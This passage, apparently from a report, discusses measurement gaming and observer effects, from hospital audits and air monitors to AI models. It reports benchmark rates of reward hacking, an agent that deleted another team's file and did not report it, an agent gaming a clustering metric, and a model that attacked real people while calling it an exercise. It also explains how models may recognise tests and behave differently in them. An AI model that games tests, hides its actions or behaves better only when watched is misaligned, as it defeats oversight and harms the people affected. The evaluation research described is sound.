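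Some people inflated their numbers to avoid standing out rather than to top the ranking. A software engineer at Microsoft told The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* that they did it so they wouldn't look like someone who "uses too little AI". A ranking can therefore distort the behaviour of people nowhere near the top.

These are anecdotes, and none of them shows what share of the tokens was wasted. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip and AI industries, considers the reports about companies such as Meta and Uber overstated. It attributes the trouble to poor incentives that it did not find at other organisations. It also reports that monthly budgets, ranging from $250 to tens of thousands of dollars, are now the norm, and that employees game these too by shifting work to other subscriptions to make their allowance last.

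### AI models that pass a test without doing the task

Researchers call it "reward hacking" when an AI model takes a shortcut that satisfies a test without accomplishing what the test was for. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes measurements that the AI safety firm Gray Swan published in December 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reward hacked in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. In one case, an agent had to free up space in file storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

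Gray Swan used only 25 scenarios and repeated each variant five times, so the 0.8% is weaker evidence about other situations.

Rates of reward hacking differ greatly between studies because the opportunities for it differ. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave agents machine-learning tasks with a shortcut planted in them. AI judges classified the final submission as reward hacking in 57.1% of their decisions, ranging from 16% to 83% by type of task. Changing the agents' instructions lowered the rate by only about six percentage points. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested older models on other tasks and found rates from zero for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

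The measured rate also depends on the definition. On the *BAITBENCH* task with the lowest rate, agents frequently looked at the test answers and used them to choose between candidate solutions. The judges had instructions not to count this by itself if the submitted solution did not benefit from the leak. A stricter definition would have produced a much higher rate for the same conduct.

*Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) compared the same agents across tasks. No agent cheated in any run on a set of competition mathematics problems, but the checkers flagged most runs on another test. Across all tasks, GLM-5.2 averaged 1.6 instances of cheating per run, and OpenAI's models averaged between 0.1 and 0.3. A low rate can therefore come from a well-behaved model or from a test with few opportunities to cheat. Most reports of such rates omit the number of opportunities, or exposure.

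A behavioural measure can become less informative if a developer uses it both to train and to check a model. Anyone who relies on a developer's test results should therefore ask whether the developer kept the test out of training.

### What the remedies cost

Selection on noise is the easiest problem to fix. The bank can choose its best approver on January's figures and then judge that person on February's, which takes an extra month. For leaderboards, Singh and colleagues propose the similarly simple rule that every submitted score must become public.

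*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* recommends using several measures together with qualitative accounts. The bank could track how long each request stays open and what share of planted frauds each approver stops. An approver can fake the first by leaving a request open without reading it, but it is hard to fake both at once. However, measures can conflict. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026), an AI agent had to improve a system for sorting items into groups, and it raised its score by making the groups smaller until many held a single item. The researchers limited the number of levels and added another measure. In 15 runs after that, the agent never met all three of their criteria at once, and they concluded that the criteria conflicted. Somebody then has to decide which measure to sacrifice. If managers avoid the decision by combining everything into one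 weighted score, that score becomes the new target.

The bank could also keep its measures secret, or draw one each month from a list of ten and announce it afterwards. This makes gaming harder, but approvers cannot learn from a secret standard or dispute an unfair one. Outsiders cannot check it either. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raises this concern about organisations that hide some or all of their process for evaluating AI models. Rotation also prevents comparison over time. If the bank measures reading time in January and frauds stopped in February, it cannot tell whether checking improved.

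Test questions also become harder to keep secret the more they are used. A company that runs its own model for Chatbot Arena receives every question that visitors ask it. The questions change daily, which makes memorising them less useful, but this did not stop companies from publishing only their best scores.

Independent checks on outcomes measure more directly what the bank cares about. A separate department could telephone 300 randomly chosen customers a month and ask whether they had requested the change. At ten minutes a call, this would take 50 hours. But if one change in 1,000 is fraudulent, the department would expect to find only 0.3 frauds a month even if approvers stopped none, so it would also have to submit forged requests to test them. Serious harms are often too rare to use as a measure, as deaths in driverless cars are even after 270 million miles. The chosen outcome can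 also be the wrong one. At Texas City, BP relied on the injury rate, which counted real harm to people, and misjudged the risk of explosions as a result.

Separating measurement from reward means using the numbers to plan staffing and training, and leaving them out of pay. Texas City provides some evidence that people can then do less of the measured work. The refinery kept a list of actions needed to prevent fires, explosions and chemical releases, and until 2003 the share of these actions completed counted towards bonuses. That share fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, against a target of 90%, and the responsible manager said the fall followed the change to the bonus formula. Some of the actions counted in the earlier 95% may have been completed only on paper, in which case the work actually done fell by less than the recorded share.

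The separation also works only if staff believe in it. Feedbagel's *Amazon employees inflate AI tool usage stats amid workplace pressure* reports that employees inflated their token counts even though Amazon discouraged managers from judging people by them. Employees who can see a ranking may reasonably assume that their managers look at it too.

### Paperwork as a target

Attestations and compliance metrics are even easier to game, so these problems don't justify going back to them. Texas City had plenty of both. Before the explosion, staff ticked off steps in the start-up procedure that nobody had carried out, and marked an outdated version of the procedure as current. Hazard reviewers had classed overfilling the tower as not credible.

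The four mechanisms apply to paperwork as well as behaviour. A company that asks several auditors for a quote and hires the most lenient is selecting on the auditor's leniency rather than its own safety. When training completion rises from 60% to 90%, more people may have learned something, but the last few points may come from people who click through the slides on the deadline. Careful companies may hold more certificates even if the certificates did not make them careful. A company that wants to game the process can file minutes of board meetings that never took place.

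Attestations have one protection that token counts lack: a person who signs a false statement may face legal consequences. Gaming behaviour can also waste more than gaming paperwork. A careless signature takes a minute, while Meta's top user may have run up a bill of more than a million dollars. But faking a behavioural measure usually leaves a trace. The log showing that approvers opened every request also contains the 62,000 two-second approvals, which the analyst can count, whereas an attestation that the head of operations signs without checking looks the same as one signed after a month of checks.

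## Does being watched change the behaviour?

Suppose the hypothetical bank sets no target and pays no bonus. Once a month, an internal auditor spends a day beside the approvers and counts how many requests they open. They open 96% that day and 68% on the other 19 working days, when nobody sits beside them. The auditor reports 96%, although the monthly average is about 69%.

The auditor counted correctly, but the auditor's day was unlike the other 19 days. This is the observer effect. It differs from a Goodhart effect, in which an opened request would no longer show that someone had read it. Here an opened request means what it always did. Neither a better definition nor a larger count on the same day would correct the problem, so the bank has to find out what approvers do when the auditor is away.

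### What the Hawthorne data showed

Many people call this the Hawthorne effect, after a telephone equipment factory near Chicago. Between 1924 and 1927, engineers there varied the lighting to see how it affected output. In the usual account, output rose with every change, even when the engineers dimmed the lights, because the workers were responding to the attention.

*Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?* (Levitt and List, 2009) analyses data from the original lighting experiments that most scholars believed no longer existed. Levitt and List found the data in archives in Milwaukee and Boston, and concluded that the famous pattern of output rising with every change in lighting was "entirely fictional". The engineers had made every change on a Monday, and output jumped just as much on Mondays when the lighting stayed the same.

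Some weaker signs of an observer effect remained. Output was 3% to 4% higher during experiments than before them, but this difference disappeared when Levitt and List allowed for month-to-month changes in each room. Workers also responded slightly more to the lamps, which they knew the engineers controlled, than to daylight, but a typical change in the lamps altered output by less than 1%.

Later research provides better evidence than the original Hawthorne studies that being watched changes behaviour. *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* covers 19 studies designed to test whether taking part in research changes people's behaviour. Most found some evidence that it does, but the studies differed too much to show how large the effect is or when it occurs. An auditor therefore can't subtract a standard amount to correct for the effect, and has to measure it in each workplace.

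### Soap dispensers on two hospital wards

Hospitals have often measured hand washing by sending auditors to watch. *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring* (Srigley, Furness and colleagues, 2014) tested how much the auditors' presence changed the result. On two transplant wards in Canada, an electronic system recorded each press of a soap or sanitiser dispenser. The auditors wore electronic tags, so the researchers could work out which dispensers an auditor could see at any moment. Neither the auditors nor the staff knew the purpose of the study.

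| Dispensers | Uses per dispenser per hour | What the comparison helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Within an auditor's sight | 3.75 | |
| Elsewhere on the ward at the same time | 1.48 | A busy time of day |
| Same place, one to three weeks earlier | 1.07 | A busy part of the ward |
| Same place, one to five minutes earlier | 1.50 | Auditors going where staff were already washing their hands |

Dispenser use was 2.5 to 3.5 times as high with an auditor in view. The third comparison is especially persuasive because so little else is likely to change on a ward within five minutes. But the study included only 12 audits, and the threefold increase applies to hallway dispensers, since auditors seldom entered patients' rooms (Medical Xpress, *Health-care worker hand hygiene rates increase three-fold when auditors visible*, 2014).

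A dispenser count also leaves out the occasions when someone should have washed their hands and did not. A study in an intensive care unit in São Paulo, *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance*, used sensors that detected those occasions too. When human observers and sensors worked at the same time, they recorded fairly similar compliance rates, 56% and 51% in one phase and 65% and 71% in another. With no observer present, the sensors recorded a rate of 40% over 26,421 occasions. Some of the drop may come from night shifts, because the sensors ran all night and staff may wash their hands less often then.

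The improvement doesn't seem to last. Vaisman, Bannerman and Matelski (2020), in *Out of sight, out of mind*, used electronic counts to track hand washing after auditors had left a ward, and found that the effect lasted only a limited time. If the same is true at the bank, a monthly visit will do little to improve behaviour after the day of the visit.

### Cleaner air on one day in six

Organisations can change their behaviour in response to a monitoring schedule as well as a visit. Many US monitors for fine particles in the air have run only one day in six, because a technician has to collect and replace a filter. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used to publish the dates a year in advance. A county that breaks the federal limits faces costly restrictions, so local officials and factories have a reason to care about air quality on those dates in particular.

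In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite measurements of particles around 1,193 monitoring sites from 2001 to 2013 to find out what happened on the other five days. The air was on average 1.6% dirtier on unmonitored days. The five unmonitored days did not differ significantly from one another, and pollution dropped only on the day the monitor ran.

Zou also looked for the gap in places where nobody had a reason to create one, although a natural six-day cycle in pollution is hard to imagine. There was no gap around sites with daily monitors, or around monitors that ran on the same schedule but measured other pollutants with no legal limit. Zou then followed 490 sites where the authorities had removed a monitor. The gap was about 2.1% before the removal and closed afterwards.

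The average gap of 1.6% is small, about the size of the difference between weekdays and weekends. But the observer effect was largest where an accurate reading mattered most. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's readings in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and it was close to zero when they had been well below.

Officials may have caused part of the gap by timing their public alerts, which ask people to drive less and save energy. Zou found that an alert was 10% more likely to begin on a monitored day. That difference amounts to only about 100 of the 6,232 alerts in the data, too few to explain the whole gap. Gaps also tended to be larger in counties with many makers of wood products, which often run below capacity and can adjust their output. Zou inferred the response from its timing and did not observe any factory or official acting on the monitoring schedule.

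The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) estimated that from 2014 to 2020 pollution was about 9% higher when monitors on a one-in-three-day schedule were off, but its analysis of the one-in-six-day schedule was inconclusive. Studying earlier years, Zou had found almost the reverse, with a gap of less than 0.3% at one-in-three-day sites that could have been due to chance. Both analyses found gaps, but they cover different years and estimate pollution in different ways, so it is unclear which schedule is worse.

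The inspector general also found a gap of about 4% at sites with daily monitors. Those monitors are scheduled to run every day, so the gap must come from days when a monitor did not run as scheduled, as in the shutdowns that Mu and colleagues studied.

The air was significantly worse on days without monitoring at 151 of 423 intermittent sites (36%) and 22 of 609 daily sites (4%). Thirty-one of these sites would have gone from meeting the current federal limit to breaking it if their readings had reflected the air on the other days. The inspector general stressed that the analysis did not show malicious behaviour at any specific site. The EPA's air office replied that its own analyses did not support the findings, but it did not share those analyses. It had already agreed to stop publishing the calendar.

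### Cars that recognised a test

Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that recognised the conditions of an official emissions test and reduced nitrogen oxide emissions while the test lasted. On the road, the same cars emitted many times the legal limit. The laboratory equipment was accurate, but the standard procedure helped the software recognise the test. Researchers exposed the difference by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board.

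Zou compares the monitored days to the Volkswagen case because in both, pollution was lower when it was being measured than it normally was. Responses to observation differ in how much planning they involve, however. A nurse who washes more carefully in front of an auditor may not notice doing so, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write the software. The Volkswagen case also shows that a product can respond to observation when nobody is present to make the decision, which makes it the closest parallel to an AI model under test.

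### Measuring whether a model recognises a test

An AI model can recognise a test from clues in the task, such as an oddly convenient opportunity to break a rule. Researchers look for this recognition, called evaluation awareness, by asking the model, reading its reasoning, probing its internal activity, or comparing its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use.

Researchers can show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test or from real use. Needham and colleagues published the first systematic study of this in 2025, using nine leading models and 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best score in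 the 2025 study was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

Li and colleagues, two of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, updated the method in September 2026. They collected 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones, and asked each model up to five questions about each. One question was whether anyone would suffer in the real world if the answer were subtly wrong. The score for each transcript is a simple share:

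test score = answers that indicate a test ÷ questions asked

The 12 models had AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. Each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones. The top score is higher than in 2025, but the transcripts and questions have changed since then, so the trend within each company is better evidence of progress.

The results also depend on which model wrote the transcripts and which questions were used. Every model rated conversations written by Claude models as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models. The writer's identity accounted for 11% of the variation in scores for real transcripts, when it should have accounted for none. A fixed set of questions that worked well for one model could lower another's AUROC by as much as 0.08, more than the difference between many of the models.

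Asking a model directly probably overstates how often it would think of the matter unprompted, so Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound. The result is an upper bound only if the model answers honestly, which they did not test.

#### Reading the reasoning

A model's written reasoning can show whether it considers, unprompted, that it may be in a test. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card (a developer's report on a new model) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the share of cases with stated awareness of being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. This method gives a lower bound on awareness, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. Models that write no reasoning mention tests less than 1% of the time, but they may still recognise them.

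OpenAI counts a broader category, which it calls metagaming, after the tabletop gaming term for using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) distinguishes two levels. In verbalised metagaming, the model's reasoning mentions how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. In oversight gaming, the model also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test result is meant to show.

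#### Probing the internal activity

A probe is a simple formula that researchers fit to the numbers inside a model as it reads a prompt. If the formula can separate test prompts from real ones, the model's internal activity carries information about the difference, even if its output doesn't mention it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found such information in all six models it studied, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the layer where the probe worked best. A probe shows only that the information is present, and the model may never use it.

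In April 2026, Anthropic used both internal evidence and the model's text to look for evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial digest of the system card, 83.0% of the model's turns in a behavioural audit showed no awareness and 9.4% were unclear. Another 6.5% had signs of awareness only internally, 0.8% only in the text, and 0.3% in both. Reading only the text would have found awareness in 1.1% of turns and missed the 6.5% with only internal signs.

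The same digest reports internal signs of suspicion in about 29% of transcripts from the main test suite. This figure also depends on the unit of analysis, because a transcript contains many turns and is counted if any one of them shows suspicion.

#### Comparing tests with real use

In the fourth method, the one that caught Volkswagen, a developer compares how often a model misbehaves in tests and with real customers. Only this method tests directly for a difference in behaviour. Its weakness is that real tasks differ from test tasks in many other ways. If a model misbehaves more often with customers, it may have recognised the tests, or the customers may have asked for harder things.

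Whichever method a company uses, it should test the model as it will deploy it. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) tested a model playing different characters. The character designed to be wary of exploitation was the most vocal about being tested, and at one point asked whether the evaluator was cataloguing its ethics. The study ran each question only once per character, so this is only an illustration. But it suggests that the bank's agent, with the bank's instructions, could be more or less suspicious than the same model in the developer's tests.

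### Recognising a test and acting on it

A high rate of recognition does not by itself make a test misleading. The result also depends on whether the model behaves differently when it recognises one:

rate in tests = share recognised × rate when recognised + share not recognised × rate when not recognised

Suppose the bank's agent recognises 60% of tests, and breaks a rule in 0.5% of the tests it recognises and 2% of those it does not. The tests will show a rate of 1.1%. If the agent never suspects a test in its ordinary work, it will break a rule 2% of the time there, almost twice the measured rate. If recognising a test did not change the agent's behaviour, the tests would show 2% however many of them it recognised.

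To isolate this difference, researchers change a model's awareness of being tested while keeping the task the same. They can add or delete sentences about testing in the model's written reasoning. They can also use steering, which strengthens or weakens the internal activity associated with tests.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises the results so far, which are mixed. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) found that steering changed safety-related behaviour, but the size and even the direction of the change varied between models. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that adding or removing reasoning about tests changed how often models took covert actions. Knecht and colleagues (2026), by contrast, found at most small effects on the answers of reasoning models with publicly available weights.

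These findings can all be right. Knecht and colleagues changed what the models wrote, but a model may recognise a test internally whatever its text contains. They also looked at answers, whereas covert actions give a model more to decide. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that another 2026 study found three distinct abilities: noticing a test, behaving differently because of it, and controlling that awareness. A model's strength in one did not predict its strength in the others, so a developer that reports only how often its model mentions tests has measured only one of these abilities.

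Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse, which Li and colleagues point out may happen because the model believes that actions in a simulation have no consequences. With people, one can usually guess the direction of the error, since a nurse who notices an auditor, for example, has little reason to wash their hands less. With AI models, it is unsafe to assume that real behaviour is either better or worse than behaviour in tests.

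System cards from 2026 show how hard it is to determine whether being watched changes a particular model's behaviour. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was significantly more likely than earlier models to mention being tested, and that tests could largely be distinguished from real use by the model's internal activity. Anthropic had seen "only modest behavioral effects" so far but thought the trend worth watching.

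OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, also mentioned tests much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the newsletter Transformer. Apollo Research, which tested Astra before its release, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were therefore not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a case, reported by Anthropic in 2026, in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated.

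In one test, OpenAI planted an illicit shortcut in a set of difficult hacking problems. Sol tried to use the shortcut most of the time and Astra never did. But *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a forum post, points out that in at least half of the cases Astra reasoned about how it would be graded, and argues that it probably recognised the test. Astra may have become more honest, better at spotting traps, or both. OpenAI says that readers should interpret its results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness.

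OpenAI's other main comparison depends less on staged traps. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. This is better evidence of improvement because the tasks came from real work, but a model could still detect that it was in a simulation.

### Making watched moments like the rest

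An inspector can make visits hard to predict. The EPA stopped publishing its monitoring calendar in December 2024, but this is only a partial remedy, because if a monitor runs every third day, anyone who sees the technician once can work out the other dates. Choosing the dates at random would fix that but make the technicians' rounds less convenient.

Concealing the observer works for a while. In *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs That Used Direct Observation*, hospital staff described nurses warning colleagues as soon as the auditors walked in. One hospital had used students, whom nobody recognised for about the first month. *Effect of Frequency of Changing Point-of-Use Reminder Signs* gave its observers a cover story and limited each session to 15 minutes, because earlier work suggested that hand washing increases after about that long. Short sessions give fewer observations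 per visit, and this study made most of its visits on weekdays during the day.

Testing AI models without warning does little to disguise the test, because the clues are in the task, not its timing. Developers therefore try to make tests more realistic, but it is hard to tell when they have succeeded, because a task can be realistic in one respect and artificial in another. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about tasks from two sets of realistic professional and programming work. It almost always answered that the motive behind the tasks was that someone wanted the work done. Yet it usually answered that the same tasks came from a test when asked about their origin. A developer who had asked only about motive would have thought the tests convincing.

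Replaying real work avoids having to invent a scenario. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI did this by having a new model continue conversations that users had already had with an old one. The earlier messages are still in the old model's style, and Li and colleagues found that this affects how test-like a conversation looks. Even after they replaced the last nine messages, conversations that had begun with a Claude model still looked more like real use than the others. They recommend using conversations from the same family of models as the one under test. Replays also have to simulate what happens next, because testers can't send a customer's payment a second time to see what an agent does.

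Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can try to suppress its recognition that it is being tested. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved in a test as it did with real users. They knew what behaviour the adjustment should produce because they had trained the difference into the model. For an ordinary model, a developer would have to compare the adjusted behaviour with real use to know whether the adjustment had worked.

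A continuous record removes the difference between watched and unwatched moments. Zou found no sign of a response to the monitoring schedule where a one-in-six-day monitor stood beside one that ran every day. Cost was long the obstacle to daily monitoring. By the EPA's 1993 figures, a site cost about $21,000 a year to run one day in six and $41,000 to run daily. The share of particle monitors that run intermittently fell from 58% in 2014 to 20% in 2023.

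Continuous monitoring can still miss what happens away from the monitor. The inspector general describes a company in Texas that received readings from a nearby air monitor every five minutes. According to a news organisation, the company allegedly used the readings to adjust its emissions so that the monitor would detect less. The monitor ran all day, but it measured the air in only one place, and the company could see the readings in time to react.

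The bank's approval log is already a continuous record. The bank can keep the monthly visits, which may reveal things that no log contains, and use the log to compare the auditor's day with the others. Srigley and colleagues did essentially the same with soap dispensers. In the example, the figures are 96% on the auditor's day and 68% on the others, so the bank would know to report the log's figure and to treat the auditor's as a sign of what its approvers can do when they try.

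### If the watching never stops

An observer effect distorts measurement, but the changed behaviour is often what the observer wanted. Patients presumably benefit when staff wash their hands three times as often. People near a pollution monitor also breathed cleaner air on monitored days. Zou found that after the authorities removed monitors, pollution rose on the days when the monitors would have run and barely changed on other days. Polluters had therefore been making real cuts on monitored days, not just moving emissions to other days. If observation never stopped, the improvement could be permanent and the measurements would be accurate.

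But recording people is not enough to achieve this. The staff in the Canadian study knew that the dispensers counted each press, yet they used them far less when no auditor was in view. They also knew that the data were for research, so they had little reason to expect a comment on any particular missed wash, whereas an auditor in the corridor might say something. At the bank, the log alone may therefore change little, and a supervisor who asks each morning about yesterday's unopened requests may change more. Once approvers know which number the supervisor looks at, though, a Goodhart effect may set in.

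AI models can already work under constant monitoring. OpenAI uses automated monitoring to check for misbehaviour in all of Astra's work with tools for customers. If a model behaves better when it thinks someone is checking, such monitoring makes that belief true in every task. Some evidence suggests this could help. A 2026 study cited in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* found that models may become safer after training that teaches them about evaluations, even if they never mention being tested.

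Suspecting a test can make a model more careful if it concludes that someone will check its work, or less careful if it concludes that nothing in the task is real. In July 2026, Mythos 5 attacked real people while describing them as part of the exercise, so teaching a model that any task might be a test could make that mistake more common.

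## What does observation cost the people who are observed?

A system that checks an AI agent's work also collects information about people. At the hypothetical bank, the approval log is a minute-by-minute record of twelve employees' working days. The agent's transcripts contain messages from customers, some of whom explain that they are changing accounts because of a divorce or a debt.

Employees usually know that their employer records them, but many can refuse only by leaving the job. Customers may be able to switch banks, but they seldom know which AI company processes their messages or how long it keeps them.

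### Stress and performance

Two meta-analyses have combined the results of studies of electronic monitoring at work. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) covers 73 samples with 17,512 people. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) covers 70 samples. The table gives the correlation between being monitored and each outcome, with 95% confidence intervals.

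| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues | Siegel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.19 (0.15 to 0.23) | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 (−0.12 to 0.08) | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) |
| Performance | 0.11 (0.03 to 0.19), core tasks only | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as deliberately slow work | No separate figure | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16) |

These effects are small. If stress follows a bell curve and the two groups are the same size, a correlation of 0.19 means a randomly chosen monitored worker is more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if monitoring made no difference. Siegel and colleagues argue that even a small effect could do serious harm to people whose employers monitor them for hours a day over many years.

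The evidence that monitoring improves performance is weak. When Ravid and colleagues added other kinds of performance to core tasks, the correlation between monitoring and performance fell to 0.05, and the confidence interval included zero. *The Invisible Eye* reports a more favourable result from a field study, in which employees assessed at shorter intervals had better call quality. But such gains may come at the expense of work that isn't measured. Siegel and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Stanton and Julian in which employees concentrated on the monitored parts of their work and neglected the others.

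Many of the studies took place in laboratories, which are a poor guide to stress in a real job. In one experiment, students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. Siegel and colleagues found no correlation between monitoring and stress in the laboratory, but a correlation of 0.16 in real workplaces.

### Which features help or harm

Employees respond better to monitoring when they know about it and have some control over it. Ravid and colleagues found that more transparent monitoring correlated with higher job satisfaction (0.38) and a stronger sense of fairness (0.22). Employees also saw monitoring as fairer when they had some control over its methods and timing (0.26). Too few studies had tested whether transparency reduces stress.

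Monitoring is more invasive when it covers more of what people do, singles out individuals or leaves them less control. More invasive monitoring was associated with worse performance (−0.22), though this figure comes from only six samples. Adding screenshots and keystroke counts to an approval log may therefore make employees' work worse.

The stated purpose of monitoring may also matter. Monitoring for safety or administrative reasons had a correlation of 0.20 with performance on core tasks. When the employer gave no reason, the correlation was −0.05, which could be due to chance. Siegel and colleagues found no clear differences by purpose, so the argument for explaining the purpose depends more on how people feel about monitoring than on how well they work.

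The correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.27 in the four samples where workers received feedback from the monitoring system and −0.02 in the 11 samples where they did not. This difference may come from the setting rather than the feedback, because all 11 samples without feedback came from laboratories and three of the four with feedback came from workplaces.

### Do monitored workers break more rules?

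Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, first surveyed more than 100 employees in the United States. The monitored employees were substantially more likely to report taking unapproved breaks, ignoring instructions, stealing office equipment and working slowly on purpose. The survey does not show that monitoring caused this behaviour, since employers may monitor more closely where they already have problems.

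The researchers then gave 200 other employees a series of tasks and told half of them they would be under electronic surveillance. Everyone had an opportunity to cheat, and those told about the surveillance were more likely to do so. Their article does not report how many people in each group cheated, so the size of the effect is unclear. News coverage mixed up the two studies. The headline of *Monitoring your employees at work may actually make them slack off* (Mellor, 2022) also mentions stealing, but that finding comes from the survey, not the experiment.

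Thiel and colleagues attribute the cheating to a weaker sense of responsibility. Monitored participants were more likely to place responsibility for their own behaviour on the person in charge of the surveillance. The effect was weaker when the organisers treated participants respectfully and paid them the promised reward.

Monitoring does deter some misconduct. The same article acknowledges that it can reduce theft by restaurant workers, but adds that studies in favour of monitoring generally look at cases where a specific offence brings an immediate response, such as shop workers who know they will lose their job if a camera catches them stealing. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*, on a field experiment with 768 telemarketing employees, describes the dilemma that monitoring may weed out cheats but reduce everyone else's motivation. An approver's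 log is more like the camera if somebody follows up each unopened request. Otherwise, the bank may cause resentment without deterring misconduct.

### Amazon's scanners and the limits of the law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires employers to have a legal basis for monitoring workers. Employers usually rely on legitimate interest, which applies only if the monitoring is necessary for that interest and does not override workers' rights. They must also collect and keep no more data than the purpose requires (data minimisation).

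The leading French case concerns Amazon's warehouses, where each worker carries a scanner that records every item they handle. In December 2023 France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Amazon France Logistique €32 million. The CNIL objected to three indicators (*Employee monitoring*, 2024). One flagged an item that a worker scanned less than 1.25 seconds after the last, because haste can cause errors. The other two recorded when a scanner was idle for one to ten minutes and for ten minutes or more. Amazon also kept all the data for 31 days, although the CNIL thought that weekly statistics for each employee would be enough for appraisal and training.

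In December 2025 France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, partly reversed this decision and cut the fine to €15 million. According to ACA-Europe's *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026), a bulletin on court rulings, the judges accepted all three indicators but held that Amazon had broken the minimisation rule by keeping them indiscriminately for 31 days. PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32m to €15m over warehouse monitoring* reports the court's reasoning that the speed indicator detected errors without requiring anyone to work at a given pace, and that the indicator for shorter pauses applied only just before and after scheduled breaks. But Amazon had not shown why it needed to keep each indicator for the full 31 days.

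A French bank could take some encouragement from this. A flag on approvals made within two seconds of opening a request resembles Amazon's speed indicator, because both detect work done too fast to be careful. The bank would find it harder to justify storing every approver's timings for months in case they proved useful.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has similar rules. According to ICO (2023), employers must have a clear purpose, use the least intrusive means of achieving it, and tell workers about the nature, extent and reasons for monitoring. They must also assess the impact of any monitoring that is likely to put workers' rights at high risk. CPO Magazine reports that keystroke monitoring and the collection of biometric data always require such an assessment. ICO's *Data protection and monitoring workers* adds that people are likely to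 expect much more privacy when they work at home.

Consent is one possible legal basis for monitoring, but employees who fear for their jobs cannot easily refuse. Fewer than one in five people surveyed for the regulator said they would be comfortable taking a new job if they knew the employer would monitor them, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK*.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work from biometric data, such as faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. A bank in the EU could not, for example, use AI to infer from webcam video which approvers were frustrated. The Act treats fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion, so the ban doesn't cover software that detects tired approvers. Data protection law still applies to that software.

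### Recording how staff use AI

The 2026 rankings at Meta and Amazon recorded how many tokens employees used. A log of what employees typed would be far more revealing. Someone may ask a chatbot to explain a term they are embarrassed not to know, or to help word a complaint about their manager. Staff who already hide their AI use could move to personal accounts to avoid such a log, and the employer would then know less than before.

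Monitoring staff on their personal devices would be much more intrusive. Personnel Today reports that 83% of people find the monitoring of personal devices intrusive, compared with 47% for timekeeping and access. To find out whether an approver pasted a customer's letter into a private chatbot, the bank could check what leaves its own network, but it would miss a photograph taken with the approver's phone. Asking staff anonymously may work better here, even though some will deny having done it.

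### Customers' conversations

AI companies want to keep conversations because they cannot know in advance what they will need to look for. A developer that discovers a new kind of fraud in June can search May's conversations for earlier cases only if it has kept them. OpenAI also needed stored conversations to replay in its simulations of unreleased models. But a stored conversation can leak or reach a court, and customers may say less if they expect somebody to read it.

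A company cannot always keep its promise to delete users' conversations. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times*, a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The obligation to keep new conversations ended that September. The order did not affect business clients with a no-retention contract, because OpenAI had not stored their conversations.

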